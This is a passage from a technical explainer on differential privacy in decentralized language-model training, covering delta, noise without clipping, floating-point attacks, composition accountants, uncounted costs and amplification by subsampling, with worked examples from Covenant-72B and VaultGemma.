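People often describe $\delta$ as the probability that the protection fails altogether, and the definition does permit such a failure. *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* (Canonne, 2021) gives the example of a procedure that satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ but publishes a random fraction $\delta$ of the records in full. A peer with an equal share of Covenant-72B's main phase would hold about 27 million sequences, and with $\delta = 10^{-5}$ this procedure could publish about 270 of them. The usual advice is therefore to keep $\delta$ far below one divided by the number of records.

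Gaussian noise avoids this failure because every message is possible under both datasets, so the privacy loss is always finite. It can exceed $\varepsilon$, but large excesses are much rarer than small ones. In the example with $\mu = 1$, about 5 messages in 100,000 have a loss above 4.38, and only about 3 in 10 million have a loss above 5.5.

The share of messages with loss above $\varepsilon$ is thus five times $\delta$ in this case. The two differ because $\delta$ weights each message by how far its loss exceeds $\varepsilon$. A message with loss $L$ above $\varepsilon$ counts as $1 - e^{\varepsilon - L}$, which is close to 0 for a slight excess and close to 1 for a large one. Ted's blog post *The privacy loss random variable* works through an example that adds Gaussian noise of variance 3 to a count of people. For $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, roughly 5% of outcomes exceed the limit, but the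 exact $\delta$ is about 0.011.

One noise level satisfies a curve of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pairs, and the peer can quote any of them. With $\mu = 1$, the pair might be (2, 0.021), (4.38, $10^{-5}$) or (6.55, $10^{-10}$). Reducing $\delta$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-10}$ raises $\varepsilon$ by only about 2.2. By contrast, if the procedure had a fixed one-in-100,000 chance of printing the record, no $\varepsilon$ would bring $\delta$ below $10^{-5}$.

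### Noise without clipping

The noise that Kalikman and colleagues added in their TIGER tests doesn't guarantee any finite $\varepsilon$, because without clipping there is no limit on how far one unusual text could move the gradient. The peer can't use the largest gradient norm in its own data as that limit, because a neighbouring dataset may contain a text with a larger one.

Suppose, though, that the text in question had a gradient of length 1. With the strongest noise in those tests, 0.001 per entry, the noise vector over the model's 4 billion parameters would have a length of about

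$$0.001 \times \sqrt{4 \times 10^9} \approx 63.$$

The privacy guarantee is very weak, even though the noise vector is 63 times as long as the gradient. Here $\mu$ is 1 divided by 0.001, or 1,000, and $\varepsilon$ is about half a million.

The attacker in the definition can compute the gradient of a particular text. They subtract the contributions of the other texts from the message and measure how far the remainder extends in the direction of that gradient. This measurement is close to 1 if the text was in the batch and close to 0 if it wasn't, and the noise shifts it by only about 0.001. The noise vector has a length of 63, but it is spread across 4 billion perpendicular directions, and the attacker measures only one of them. To bring $\mu$ down to 1, the peer would need to add a thousand times as much noise.

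Checking a guess this way is far easier than reconstructing an unknown text, where the attacker doesn't know which direction to look in. This helps explain how weak noise can lower an inversion attack's scores without providing a useful guarantee.

Covenant-72B's rescaling by median length also falls short of clipping, because Lidin and colleagues take the median from the messages themselves. If every peer's updates doubled in length, the reference length would double too. The rescaling also applies to each message as a whole, so it doesn't separately limit how much any one sequence contributes. Even with a fixed limit on the whole message, the noise would have to be as large as the signal, as in batch clipping.

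### Rounding errors and predictable noise

The proof assumes the noise can take any real value, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision. A standard 64-bit number has 52 bits for its fractional digits, so the gaps between storable numbers widen as the numbers grow. The program that draws the noise also starts from a limited set of random integers, so it can produce only certain values. Ilya Mironov showed in the early 2010s that such gaps can undo the protection of Laplace noise, and Jin and colleagues demonstrated an attack on Gaussian noise.

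Their attacker has two candidate batches, computes the clipped gradient of each, and subtracts each gradient from the message. The right gradient leaves the noise that was actually added, but the wrong one may leave a number that the noise program could never have produced, which lets the attacker rule out that batch. The privacy loss of such a message is infinite for any $\sigma$.

Jin and colleagues tested this on a small network with 26,010 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits using Opacus with $\varepsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.68. The attacker had to decide whether a batch of images of one digit also contained an image of a different digit. The attacker was right up to 92.56% of the time, far more often than the privacy guarantee permits. More noise made the attack more successful, because the gaps between floating-point numbers widen as the numbers get larger. When the extra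 image resembled the rest of the batch, the attacker did no better than chance.

Libraries have since added defences, such as combining several Gaussian draws into each noise value to make the individual draws harder to work out. Opacus now has a "secure mode", and diffprivlib and OpenDP have their own protections. Kalinin and Pagh (2026), in *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy*, consider these measures an improvement but note that implementations still differ from the idealised mathematics.

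A more thorough remedy is the discrete Gaussian mechanism, which uses only whole multiples of a fixed step $h$ for both the gradient and the noise. Rounding a gradient with $d$ entries to this grid can lengthen it by up to $h\sqrt{d}/2$, which raises the sensitivity. For 72.7 billion entries, keeping the increase below 1% of $C$ requires a step smaller than a ten-millionth of $C$. The time taken to generate discrete noise can also reveal information about it. Jin and colleagues found that some programs took longer to draw larger values, so an observer with a precise clock could estimate the noise and subtract it. They expect this attack to work poorly against gradients, because a program draws many values in a row. A peer can avoid the problem by generating its noise in advance.

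Kalinin and Pagh propose rounding after adding the noise instead of before. Their method gives the same result as adding ideal Gaussian noise and then rounding to a grid with a random, publicly known offset. Since this rounding is post-processing, the sensitivity does not change and the exact formula still applies. The program draws the rounded value directly, so it never releases a floating-point number whose digits could reveal information about the input.

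The random numbers must also be unpredictable. Ordinary generators in machine-learning software are built for speed, and someone who works out a generator's internal state can recreate the noise and remove it. Cryptographically secure generators prevent this but are slower, and training needs many draws. According to Kalinin and Pagh, VaultGemma used quadrillions of draws. A Covenant-sized peer that added noise once to each of 4,600 full-length messages would need about 330 trillion. The dithered method needs fewer secure random bits per draw, and in Kalinin and Pagh's experiments secure noise added about 3% to 7% to the running time.

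## Adding up the privacy loss over many messages

A peer in a long training run sends thousands of messages, and an attacker can combine them. If a peer sends the same clipped sum 100 times with fresh noise each time, the attacker can average the messages. The sum stays the same, but the noise shrinks to a tenth of its strength because independent errors partly cancel. Researchers use the term "composition" for the accumulation of privacy loss over several outputs, and "accountant" for a method or program that computes the total.

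### The privacy loss as a random variable

Let $P(m)$ be the probability density of a message $m$ if the peer's dataset is $D$, and $Q(m)$ its density for the neighbouring dataset $D'$. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, defines the privacy loss as

$$L = \ln \frac{P(m)}{Q(m)}, \qquad m \text{ drawn from } P.$$

The loss is random because the message contains random noise. A negative loss means the message is more likely under the wrong dataset than under the true one. For Gaussian noise, as shown in the previous section, the loss is normally distributed with mean $\mu^2/2$ and standard deviation $\mu$.

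Now let the peer send $k$ messages that all use the same record, with independent noise in each. The probability of the whole series is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$L = L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_k.$$

A sum of independent Gaussian variables is again Gaussian, and both the means and the variances add up. The total loss therefore has mean $k\mu^2/2$ and variance $k\mu^2$. A single message with ratio $\mu\sqrt{k}$ would have exactly the same loss distribution, so

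$$\mu_{\text{total}} = \mu\sqrt{k}.$$

If the noise varies between messages, the total is $\sqrt{\mu_1^2 + \dots + \mu_k^2}$, as Dong, Roth and Su (2019) show in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*.

For 100 messages with $\mu = 1$, where the noise in each has a standard deviation equal to the clipping length $C$, the total $\mu$ is 10. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, Balle and Wang's exact condition gives $\varepsilon \approx 92$. At $\varepsilon = 91.8$, the first term, $\Phi(-4.18)$, is about $1.46 \times 10^{-5}$ and the second, $e^{91.8}\,\Phi(-14.18)$, is about $0.45 \times 10^{-5}$, so the difference is the required $10^{-5}$. One such message has an $\varepsilon$ of only 4.38, but the guarantee for all 100 has no practical value because $e^{92}$ is about $10^{40}$.

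$\mu$ grows with the square root of the number of messages, $k$, but $\varepsilon$ grows faster. Four messages give $\varepsilon = 10.0$, and for large totals $\varepsilon$ rises almost in proportion to $k$, because the mean privacy loss is proportional to $k$. A peer that wants to lose no more privacy over 100 messages than over one message at $\mu = 1$ must limit each message to $\mu = 0.1$, which takes noise of ten times the clipping length.

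### Messages that depend on earlier ones

The derivation assumed independent messages, but the formula also holds when each message depends on those before it. This dependence arises in training because a peer computes its next gradient on a shared model that already contains its earlier contributions.

An attacker who has read the first message and the other peers' messages can work out the model on which the peer computes the second. Whatever that model is, clipping limits the record's contribution to length $C$, so the two candidate sums for the second message still differ by at most the sensitivity. The peer also adds fresh noise, so the second message leaks no more than a separate message with the same $\mu$, for every possible first message. Steinke points out that the two losses are no longer independent, but the limit on the second holds whatever the value of the first, which is enough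 to prove the same bound on the total. Dong and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for $\mu$.

The argument requires that earlier private data affect later messages only through what the peer has already released. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (van Dijk and Nguyen, 2023) describes a federated scheme that meets this condition. After each round, the client updates its own copy of the model with the noisy update it sent and discards the exact one. Its next gradient then depends on earlier batches only through noisy messages, so by the post-processing property this dependence adds no privacy loss for those batches. A peer that keeps an exact residual violates the condition. *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to peers that exchange models directly,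 without a server, including schemes that deliberately correlate the noise across steps.

### Basic and advanced composition

The oldest accounting methods start from an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair for each message instead of the full loss distribution. Basic composition adds the epsilons and adds the deltas. One message with $\mu = 1$ satisfies $(4.38, 10^{-5})$, so 100 of them satisfy

$$\varepsilon = 100 \times 4.38 = 438, \qquad \delta = 100 \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-3}.$$

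The exact $\varepsilon$ at that larger $\delta$ is about 80. To keep the total $\delta$ at $10^{-5}$, the peer would have to state each message's guarantee at $\delta = 10^{-7}$, where $\varepsilon$ is 5.35. The total $\varepsilon$ would then be 535.

Basic composition is loose because it adds up worst cases that almost never occur together. In the coin-tossing example, a developer answers a rival's question about a memo truthfully only part of the time, with $\varepsilon = 1.1$. Suppose the rival asks 100 times and the memo is in the corpus. Basic composition gives 110, but the loss reaches that value only if all 100 answers are yes, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 trillion. A typical result is 75 yes and 25 no, with a loss of 55. In the Gaussian example, the total loss has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, so a loss of 438 would lie almost 39 standard deviations above the mean.

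Advanced composition, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan published in 2010, uses this fact. In the form that Steinke gives, $k$ messages that each satisfy $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ together satisfy

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \frac{k\varepsilon^2}{2} + \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}, \qquad \delta_{\text{total}} = k\delta + \delta',$$

where the peer can choose $\delta'$. The first term limits the average loss and the second allows for random variation around it. With $\delta' = 10^{-5}$ the running example gives

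$$959 + 210 \approx 1{,}170,$$

which is worse than basic composition. The theorem allows for every mechanism with $\varepsilon = 4.38$, and some of these have a much higher average loss than Gaussian noise does. For 100 messages and this $\delta'$, advanced composition improves on basic composition only if each message's $\varepsilon$ is below about 1.04. Steinke's full theorem lets the peer take the smaller of the two results, which here is 438.

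With ten times the noise, each message has $\mu = 0.1$ and satisfies $(0.447, 10^{-7})$. Over 100 messages, basic composition gives an $\varepsilon$ of 44.7. Advanced composition lowers this to 31.4, which is still far above the exact value of 4.38.

Better theorems about pairs can't close this gap, because a pair is only one point on the curve of guarantees that a mechanism satisfies. Dong and colleagues show that no single pair describes the result of composition exactly. When the pairs differ from message to message, even finding the best total is #P-complete, which places it in a class of counting problems with no known efficient algorithm.

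### Tracking the moments of the loss

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, kept more information about the noise. Their moments accountant tracks a function of the loss,

$$\alpha(\lambda) = \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda L}\big],$$

for a range of positive numbers $\lambda$. Large values of $\lambda$ give more weight to rare, large losses. The function is useful because it adds up over messages, even when later ones depend on earlier ones. For the running example the calculation has four steps.

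1. One Gaussian message has $\alpha(\lambda) = \lambda(\lambda+1)\mu^2/2$, which is $\lambda(\lambda+1)/2$ for $\mu = 1$.
2. A hundred messages have $\alpha(\lambda) = 50\lambda(\lambda+1)$.
3. Markov's inequality, a general limit on how often a positive quantity can be large, gives $\delta \le e^{\alpha(\lambda) - \lambda\varepsilon}$. Solving for $\varepsilon$ with $\delta = 10^{-5}$ gives $\varepsilon = 50(\lambda+1) + 11.5/\lambda$.
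4. The best choice is $\lambda = 0.48$, for which $\varepsilon = 74 + 24 = 98$.

A program that tried only whole numbers would settle on $\lambda = 1$ and return 111.5.

The moments accountant made private training of neural networks far more practical. Abadi and colleagues give an example with 10,000 steps, noise of four times the clipping length, batches of 1% of the data and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. With the moments accountant, $\varepsilon$ is 1.26, compared with 9.34 under the best earlier composition theorem. Both figures rely on amplification by subsampling, which requires that the attacker not know which examples were in each batch.

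Rényi differential privacy, which Mironov introduced in 2017, tracks essentially the same function in different notation. It uses the order $\lambda + 1$ and divides $\alpha(\lambda)$ by $\lambda$. According to Rinberg and colleagues, accountants based on it replaced the original moments accountant in many settings. Concentrated differential privacy reduces the whole function to one number $\rho$, chosen so that $\alpha(\lambda) \le \lambda(\lambda+1)\rho$ for every $\lambda$. Gaussian noise has $\rho = \mu^2/2$, and $\rho$ adds up over messages. In the example the total is 50, and

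$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)} = 50 + 48 = 98.$$

A single $\rho$ is easy to record, but it can't represent amplification by subsampling. The Rényi version can, because it uses a separate value for each order.

All three methods describe the Gaussian losses in the example exactly. The excess over 92 comes from the last step, which uses Markov's inequality to convert the moments into an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair. A tighter conversion in Steinke's chapter lowers the result to 96.0.

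### Gaussian and numerical accountants

Gaussian differential privacy describes a guarantee by how well an attacker can test whether a record is present. A test can raise a false alarm or miss the record, and reducing one kind of error increases the other. A mechanism satisfies the definition with parameter $\mu$ if detecting the record is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres $\mu$ apart. This description is exact for messages with Gaussian noise, so the accountant needs only the square-root rule and one final conversion, and it returns 91.8.

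Other mechanisms need an approximation. Dong and colleagues prove a central limit theorem, which states that many small privacy losses of almost any kind together behave like a Gaussian loss. The approximation can be very close by ordinary statistical standards and still be too coarse for a $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$. For one common case with a total $\mu$ of 1, their simulations suggest an error in the test's error rates of about 0.1 divided by the number of messages. For 100 messages that is 0.001, a hundred times $\delta$. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) tested accountants on DP-SGD with batches containing a thousandth of the examples and noise of 0.8 times the clipping length. The Gaussian approximation substantially understated $\varepsilon$, making training look more private than it was, and the Rényi accountant substantially overstated it.

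Numerical accountants avoid both problems by computing the distribution of the total loss directly. The program divides the possible values of the loss into narrow intervals and records the probability of each. It then combines these tables for all the messages, using the fast Fourier transform (FFT), a standard algorithm that makes the calculation quick. From the final table it reads off

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, 1 - e^{\varepsilon - L})\big],$$

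which is the same weighting of excess losses that the previous section described for one message.

The program has to apply this to the worst pair of neighbouring datasets, but the worst pair for one message may not be the worst for a hundred. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, explain that accounting programs solve this with a dominating pair, two distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs for any neighbouring datasets. Dividing the loss into intervals also introduces rounding errors. *Connect the Dots* (2022) derives the best possible rounding method that never understates the loss, and Gopi and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds that nearly coincide. Koskela and Honkela (2021), in *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT*, extended the method to runs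 that mix different mechanisms.

| Method | What it keeps for each message | Total $\varepsilon$ | Total $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | one $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair | 438 | $10^{-3}$ |
| Basic composition, smaller $\delta$ per message | one $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair | 535 | $10^{-5}$ |
| Advanced composition | one $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair | 1,170 | $1.01 \times 10^{-3}$ |
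| Moments, Rényi or concentrated | moments of the loss | 98.0 | $10^{-5}$ |
| The same with a sharper conversion | moments of the loss | 96.0 | $10^{-5}$ |
| Gaussian differential privacy | $\mu$ | 91.8 | $10^{-5}$ |
| Numerical accountant | the loss distribution | 91.8, up to a chosen error | $10^{-5}$ |

Numerical accounting is standard in recent research software. Sarwate and colleagues list several FFT accountants, many with open-source code. *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms* (2026) and Rinberg and colleagues both build on the accountant by Gopi and colleagues. A peer needs a numerical accountant mainly when it claims amplification by subsampling, because the privacy loss is then no longer Gaussian. If the peer assumes that the attacker knows every batch, the square-root rule gives the exact answer.

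### Which messages to count

In all of these formulas, $k$ is the number of messages that use a given record, which can be far smaller than the number the peer sends. A peer with an equal share of Covenant-72B's main phase sends about 4,600 messages, each computed from 5,760 new sequences. If the peer goes through its corpus once, each sequence enters one message, so its privacy loss is that of a single message. Using $k = 4{,}600$ in the square-root rule would overstate $\mu$ by a factor of 68. Counting one message per sequence assumes that the peer carries nothing about the sequence into later messages, but Covenant-72B's residuals do carry such information.

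A peer with less text has to reuse it. If its corpus held 576,000 sequences, slightly more than a fiftieth of an equal share, it would use each one 46 times over the same 4,600 messages, and $\mu$ would be 6.8 times as high as if it used each sequence once. A hospital with a small archive would therefore need far more noise than a publisher with a large one to give each record the same protection.

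The privacy loss also depends on whether repeated text falls into one message or several. Suppose a peer wants to protect documents instead of sequences and draws one document seven times, as VaultGemma's pipeline can. Each copy alone has $\mu = 1$. Seven copies in seven different messages give a total $\mu$ of $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.6, and an $\varepsilon$ of about 14. If all seven fall into one message, their contributions can add up to a length of $7C$, which gives $\mu = 7$ and an $\varepsilon$ of about 54. Bellet and colleagues list every pattern in which a record may take part and calculate the sensitivity for the worst one. A peer can lower that worst case by spacing the copies out.

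A message adds to the privacy loss as soon as someone else can read it, so a peer in a run like Covenant-72B would have to count even the uploads that the validator didn't select.

### Costs that the total often omits

An accountant covers only the outputs that its user enters, and published figures often leave some out. The most common omission is hyperparameter tuning, the trial runs that developers use to choose settings such as step size and clipping length. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) notes that developers still commonly tune a private algorithm exhaustively but count only the final run. Suppose a group of peers tries eight settings and then does a final run, and each of the nine runs has a total $\mu$ of 1 for a certain record. For anyone who saw the messages from all nine runs, the total $\mu$ is 3, and $\varepsilon$ is 16.7 instead of 4.38.

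A developer that tunes alone and releases only the best result can have a smaller privacy loss than this. *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (2018) introduced a method that randomizes the number of trials so that the best result reveals less about the others, and *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) adapted it to Rényi accounting. *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) finds that the leading methods still add significant privacy loss, more than the 2018 paper's phrase "essentially for free" suggests. It also cites an earlier result that counting every trial with a Rényi accountant often does better than the 2018 method when the number of trials is moderate.

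Neither method helps with trials that peers run together, because both require the losing trials to stay secret, and the other participants have already received the messages from every trial. The peers must therefore either count the privacy loss from all the trials or tune on public text. van Dijk and Nguyen suggest choosing the clipping length from public data or from an earlier, related task. This adds no privacy loss, but the settings may suit the private corpus less well if its text is very different.

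Restarts are easier to overlook. After a crash, a peer may restore a checkpoint and recompute a message from the same batch. If it sends the message with fresh noise, the recipients have two noisy copies, and the record's $\mu$ for that batch rises by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Restoring the random number generator along with the checkpoint can be much worse. If the peer then draws the same noise for a different sum, perhaps because the shared model has changed, a recipient can subtract one message from the other and remove the noise completely. A peer can avoid both problems by storing each noisy message before sending it and resending exactly that message after a crash, which reveals nothing new.

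Developers also use private text to check a model's progress. If a peer stops training early because the loss on its private validation set has risen, or publishes the score, it has released another output computed from private data. Van Dijk and Nguyen's scheme avoids this by testing on a public dataset. Otherwise, the peer can add noise to the score and count the release toward its total privacy loss. With 10,000 validation documents and each document's loss capped at 10, removing one document changes the sum by at most 10. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 100 to the sum gives $\mu = 0.1$ and typically shifts the average by 0.01 (treating the number of documents as public). The peer could check its progress 100 times for a total $\mu$ of 1. If it never trains on the validation documents, these checks don't add to the privacy loss for any training record.

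Developers rarely use a valuable corpus for only one run. A developer may join a second collaboration a year later, and the guarantee for the first run does not cover a reader who has the messages from both. Composition lets the developer set a lifetime limit for the corpus and count each run against it, if someone keeps a record. For Gaussian noise, that record should contain $\mu$. Two runs with $\mu = 1$ have a combined $\mu$ of 1.41, so $\varepsilon$ is about 6.6 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. A developer who had kept only the two published $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pairs would have to add them and report $\varepsilon = 8.8$ at twice the $\delta$.

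## Why small epsilons depend on hidden batches

The square-root rule holds even if the attacker knows which messages use a given record. If the peer picks its batches at random and keeps the choice secret, the same noise gives a much smaller $\varepsilon$. Researchers call this amplification by subsampling, and VaultGemma's $\varepsilon$ of 2 depends on it. A peer in a joint run may not be able to claim this smaller $\varepsilon$, because the other participants may know what it trained on and when.

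### One message from a hidden batch

The standard analysis assumes Poisson sampling, in which the peer builds each batch by including each record independently with probability $q$.

Let $P(S)$ be the probability that the message falls in a set $S$ when the batch contains a certain record, and $Q(S)$ the probability when it doesn't. If the record is in the corpus, the batch contains it only with probability $q$, so the message falls in $S$ with probability $(1-q)Q(S) + qP(S)$. Suppose that a message from a known batch satisfies $(\varepsilon_0, \delta_0)$-differential privacy. Then $P(S) \le e^{\varepsilon_0}Q(S) + \delta_0$, and

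$$(1-q)Q(S) + qP(S) \;\le\; \big[1 + q(e^{\varepsilon_0}-1)\big]\,Q(S) + q\delta_0.$$

The message from the hidden batch therefore satisfies the definition with

$$\varepsilon = \ln\big(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon_0}-1)\big), \qquad \delta = q\delta_0.$$

Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, prove the same bound with the two datasets swapped, as the definition also requires.

One message with $\mu = 1$ satisfies $(4.38, 10^{-5})$-differential privacy. If the batch is hidden and each record enters it with probability $q = 1/1{,}000$, $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.076 and $\delta$ to $10^{-8}$. Hiding the batch helps much less when the noise is weak, because it can never lower $\varepsilon$ by more than $\ln(1/q)$, which is 6.9 here. A message with $\mu = 10$ has an $\varepsilon$ of 92 if the batch is known and 85 if it is hidden.

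### VaultGemma with and without the secret

According to *VaultGemma*, Google reached its guarantee ($\varepsilon = 2.0$ at $\delta = 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$) with 100,000 steps, an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The training data came to 13 trillion tokens, and if Google packed all of them into sequences of 1,024 tokens, then

$$\frac{13 \times 10^{12}}{1{,}024} \approx 12.7 \text{ billion sequences}, \qquad q = \frac{517{,}989}{12.7 \times 10^9} \approx \frac{1}{24{,}500}.$$

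Over 100,000 steps, the average sequence enters about four batches.

In each of those four steps, the sequence has $\mu = 1/0.614 = 1.63$. A typical message from such a step is about 3.8 times as likely with the sequence as without it to someone who knows the batch, but only about 1.0001 times as likely to someone who knows only $q$. The remaining risk comes mostly from very rare messages in which the noise looks like a strong signal from the sequence. A Gaussian approximation misses these messages, so for VaultGemma's settings it gives a total $\mu$ of about 0.05 and an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.3, far below the 2.0 that Google obtained with a numerical accountant.

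Now suppose an observer knew which four steps used a sequence. The square-root rule gives

$$\mu = \frac{\sqrt{4}}{0.614} = 3.26,$$

and Balle and Wang's condition turns this into $\varepsilon \approx 25.4$ at the same $\delta$. The guarantee would then allow an outcome to become about 100 billion times as likely because of one sequence, compared with 7.4 times under the published figure. Poisson sampling also draws some sequences more often than others. Nearly 1% of them would enter ten or more batches, and at ten the observer's $\varepsilon$ would be about 45. To keep $\varepsilon$ at 2 for a sequence with four known uses, Google would have needed a noise multiplier of about 6, ten times the actual one. If the pool held fewer than 12.7 billion sequences, each would have had more uses, and the gap would be wider.

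VaultGemma's published $\varepsilon$ is still correct for the way Google trained and released the model. Google drew the batches on its own machines and released only the finished model, so outsiders had no way to learn which steps used a sequence. A peer that uses the same noise multiplier in a different situation can't expect the same $\varepsilon$.

VaultGemma's accounting, however, assumes that the attacker sees all 100,000 noisy gradients and lacks only the batch assignments. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) cites a result that, under Poisson sampling, releasing only the final model does not in general allow a better guarantee. A peer that sends every noisy gradient to its rivals is therefore no worse off in this respect than Google was, if it can keep its batches secret.

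### Whether rivals can keep batches secret

Covenant-72B was not designed for such secrecy. Lidin and colleagues prepared the text in shards (fixed portions of the dataset), hosted them online and assigned some to each peer. When the validator compares assigned and random text, it tests whether a peer trained on particular text, and amplification requires the peer to hide that kind of information.

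In a run on private corpora, each peer could draw its batches with a secret random generator, because the other peers would not need to know the draws to average the messages. But the benefit disappears if the peer works through its files in a known order or publishes its random seed so that others can reproduce the run. It also disappears if the collaboration keeps a check like Covenant's and requires peers to tell a validator which texts they used in each round. The validator could then compute the privacy loss with the square-root rule, even if the other peers could not.

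The size of each batch must stay secret too. An attacker who knows how many other records a batch contains can tell from its size whether it also contains the record in question. A peer that sums its gradients privately and divides by a fixed expected batch size does not reveal the actual size. Feldman and colleagues study systems in which many devices send separate contributions that the server can count. They hide the true count by adding a random number of blank contributions. In a test with a million users, an average batch size of 1,000, and 5,000 steps, adding about 32 blanks per batch raised $\varepsilon$ by less than 1%.

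If the privacy unit is a peer's whole dataset, amplification by sampling requires the peer to hide whether it took part in a round. In Covenant-72B every participant could see who had uploaded a message, so this amplification was not available. According to Feldman and colleagues, some developers of federated learning have turned to methods that don't rely on sampling because participation is hard to hide.

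### Shuffled batches leak more

Most training software shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size instead of using Poisson sampling, because fixed sizes are faster and random access to a huge dataset is slow. Developers have still often reported the $\varepsilon$ for Poisson sampling. Abadi and colleagues did so in the paper that introduced the moments accountant, explaining that they assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis.

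Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed that the difference between Poisson sampling and shuffling can be large. For one pass through a dataset in 10,000 batches, with a noise multiplier of 0.5 and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, $\varepsilon$ is below 1.96 under Poisson sampling. With shuffled batches it is above 10.99, hardly better than the 11.00 for a fixed order that the attacker knows.

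Shuffling gives so little protection here because every batch must be full. Suppose each batch has three places, the record in question contributes +1 and all the others contribute −1. Without noise, the batch sums might be −3, −3 and −1. If a blank replaces the record, they become −3, −3 and −2. The third sum differs from the other two in both cases, so the attacker can identify the batch and only has to tell −1 from −2. With weak noise, this is nearly as easy as if the peer had announced the batch. Under Poisson sampling, a record doesn't take another's place, so the other records in a batch don't hint at whether it is there.

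Annamalai, Balle and colleagues confirmed the gap by experiment in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024). They ran a simplified version of DP-SGD up to a billion times, with and without a target record. This version adds noise to sums of plain numbers. They then calculated the smallest $\varepsilon$ consistent with the attacker's error rates. The table shows their figures for one pass through the data in 100 batches, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The last column comes from applying Balle and Wang's condition to a known batch.

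| Noise multiplier | Poisson sampling (upper bound) | Shuffled (measured lower bound) | Known batch (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.49 | 8.96 | 10.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 4.01 | 4.38 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.44 | 2.75 |

The Poisson column also shows that partial secrecy can help. Suppose the other peers know that a sequence belongs to a shard that its owner uses for 100 messages, but the owner samples at random within the shard. With a noise multiplier of 1, $\varepsilon$ is then 0.73 instead of 4.38.

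The problem looks milder in experiments on real networks. Annamalai and colleagues trained a small image classifier with a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 1.0 and let the attacker insert one artificial gradient into each batch. They measured an $\varepsilon$ of 3.46 with batches of 100 images, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000, which doesn't violate the claim. They found the largest gaps, up to a factor of four, when the attacker could choose every gradient. An ordinary participant in a joint run can't control another peer's data in this way. But a differential privacy guarantee must hold for every possible dataset, so a peer that quotes the Poisson figure for shuffled batches is claiming a guarantee it doesn't have.

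Shuffling can leak even more when a program forms the batches first and then shuffles only their order. Annamalai and colleagues measured an $\varepsilon$ of 1.00 in this case, against a claimed 0.1. They found this shortcut or a related one, partial shuffling, in 2.6% of the public repositories they examined, although these repositories were for training without differential privacy.

There is still no exact formula for the privacy loss of shuffled batches. A peer that shuffles can safely report the $\varepsilon$ for a known order, because shuffling never increases the loss. With VaultGemma's noise, that $\varepsilon$ would be about 25 for a sequence used once in each of four passes.

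### Random batches that fit the hardware

Truncated Poisson sampling combines independent random choices with a fixed batch size. It fills small batches with blank examples and randomly removes examples from batches that are too large. The blanks are harmless, but removal creates the same problem as shuffling, because adding one record can push out another and change the sum by $2C$.

In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua and colleagues deal with this by making removal extremely rare. If a batch exceeds the limit with probability $\Psi$, truncation over $T$ steps adds at most $T(1+e^{\varepsilon})\Psi$ to $\delta$. VaultGemma used this method. Its 2,048 chips each processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per step, which suggests a limit of 524,288 sequences. This is 6,299 above the expected batch, or almost nine standard deviations, so the added $\delta$ would be about $10^{-12}$, roughly 1% of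 the total. As a result of this margin, about 1% of the places in a typical batch are blank.

The size of a smaller batch varies more in relative terms, so a peer would have to leave a larger share of places empty. *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling* (Ganesh, 2025) reduces this waste by doubling the sensitivity only for batches that reach the limit. Feldman and colleagues' blanks also help, because they stand in for a missing record, so neighbouring batches differ in only one place even after truncation. In one test where nearly every place held a real example, $\varepsilon$ reached about 15.5 with truncation alone but stayed much closer to its original value of 1 with the blanks.

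Poisson sampling also leaves some data unused. With four expected uses per sequence, VaultGemma would have missed about 1.7% of its sequences, or more than 200 million. Random allocation avoids this by assigning each record to exactly $k$ of the $t$ steps, chosen at random. It protects privacy about as well as Poisson sampling. In Feldman and colleagues' two test settings, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 required noise multipliers of 0.74 and 2.23 with random allocation, compared with 0.75 and 2.26 with Poisson sampling.

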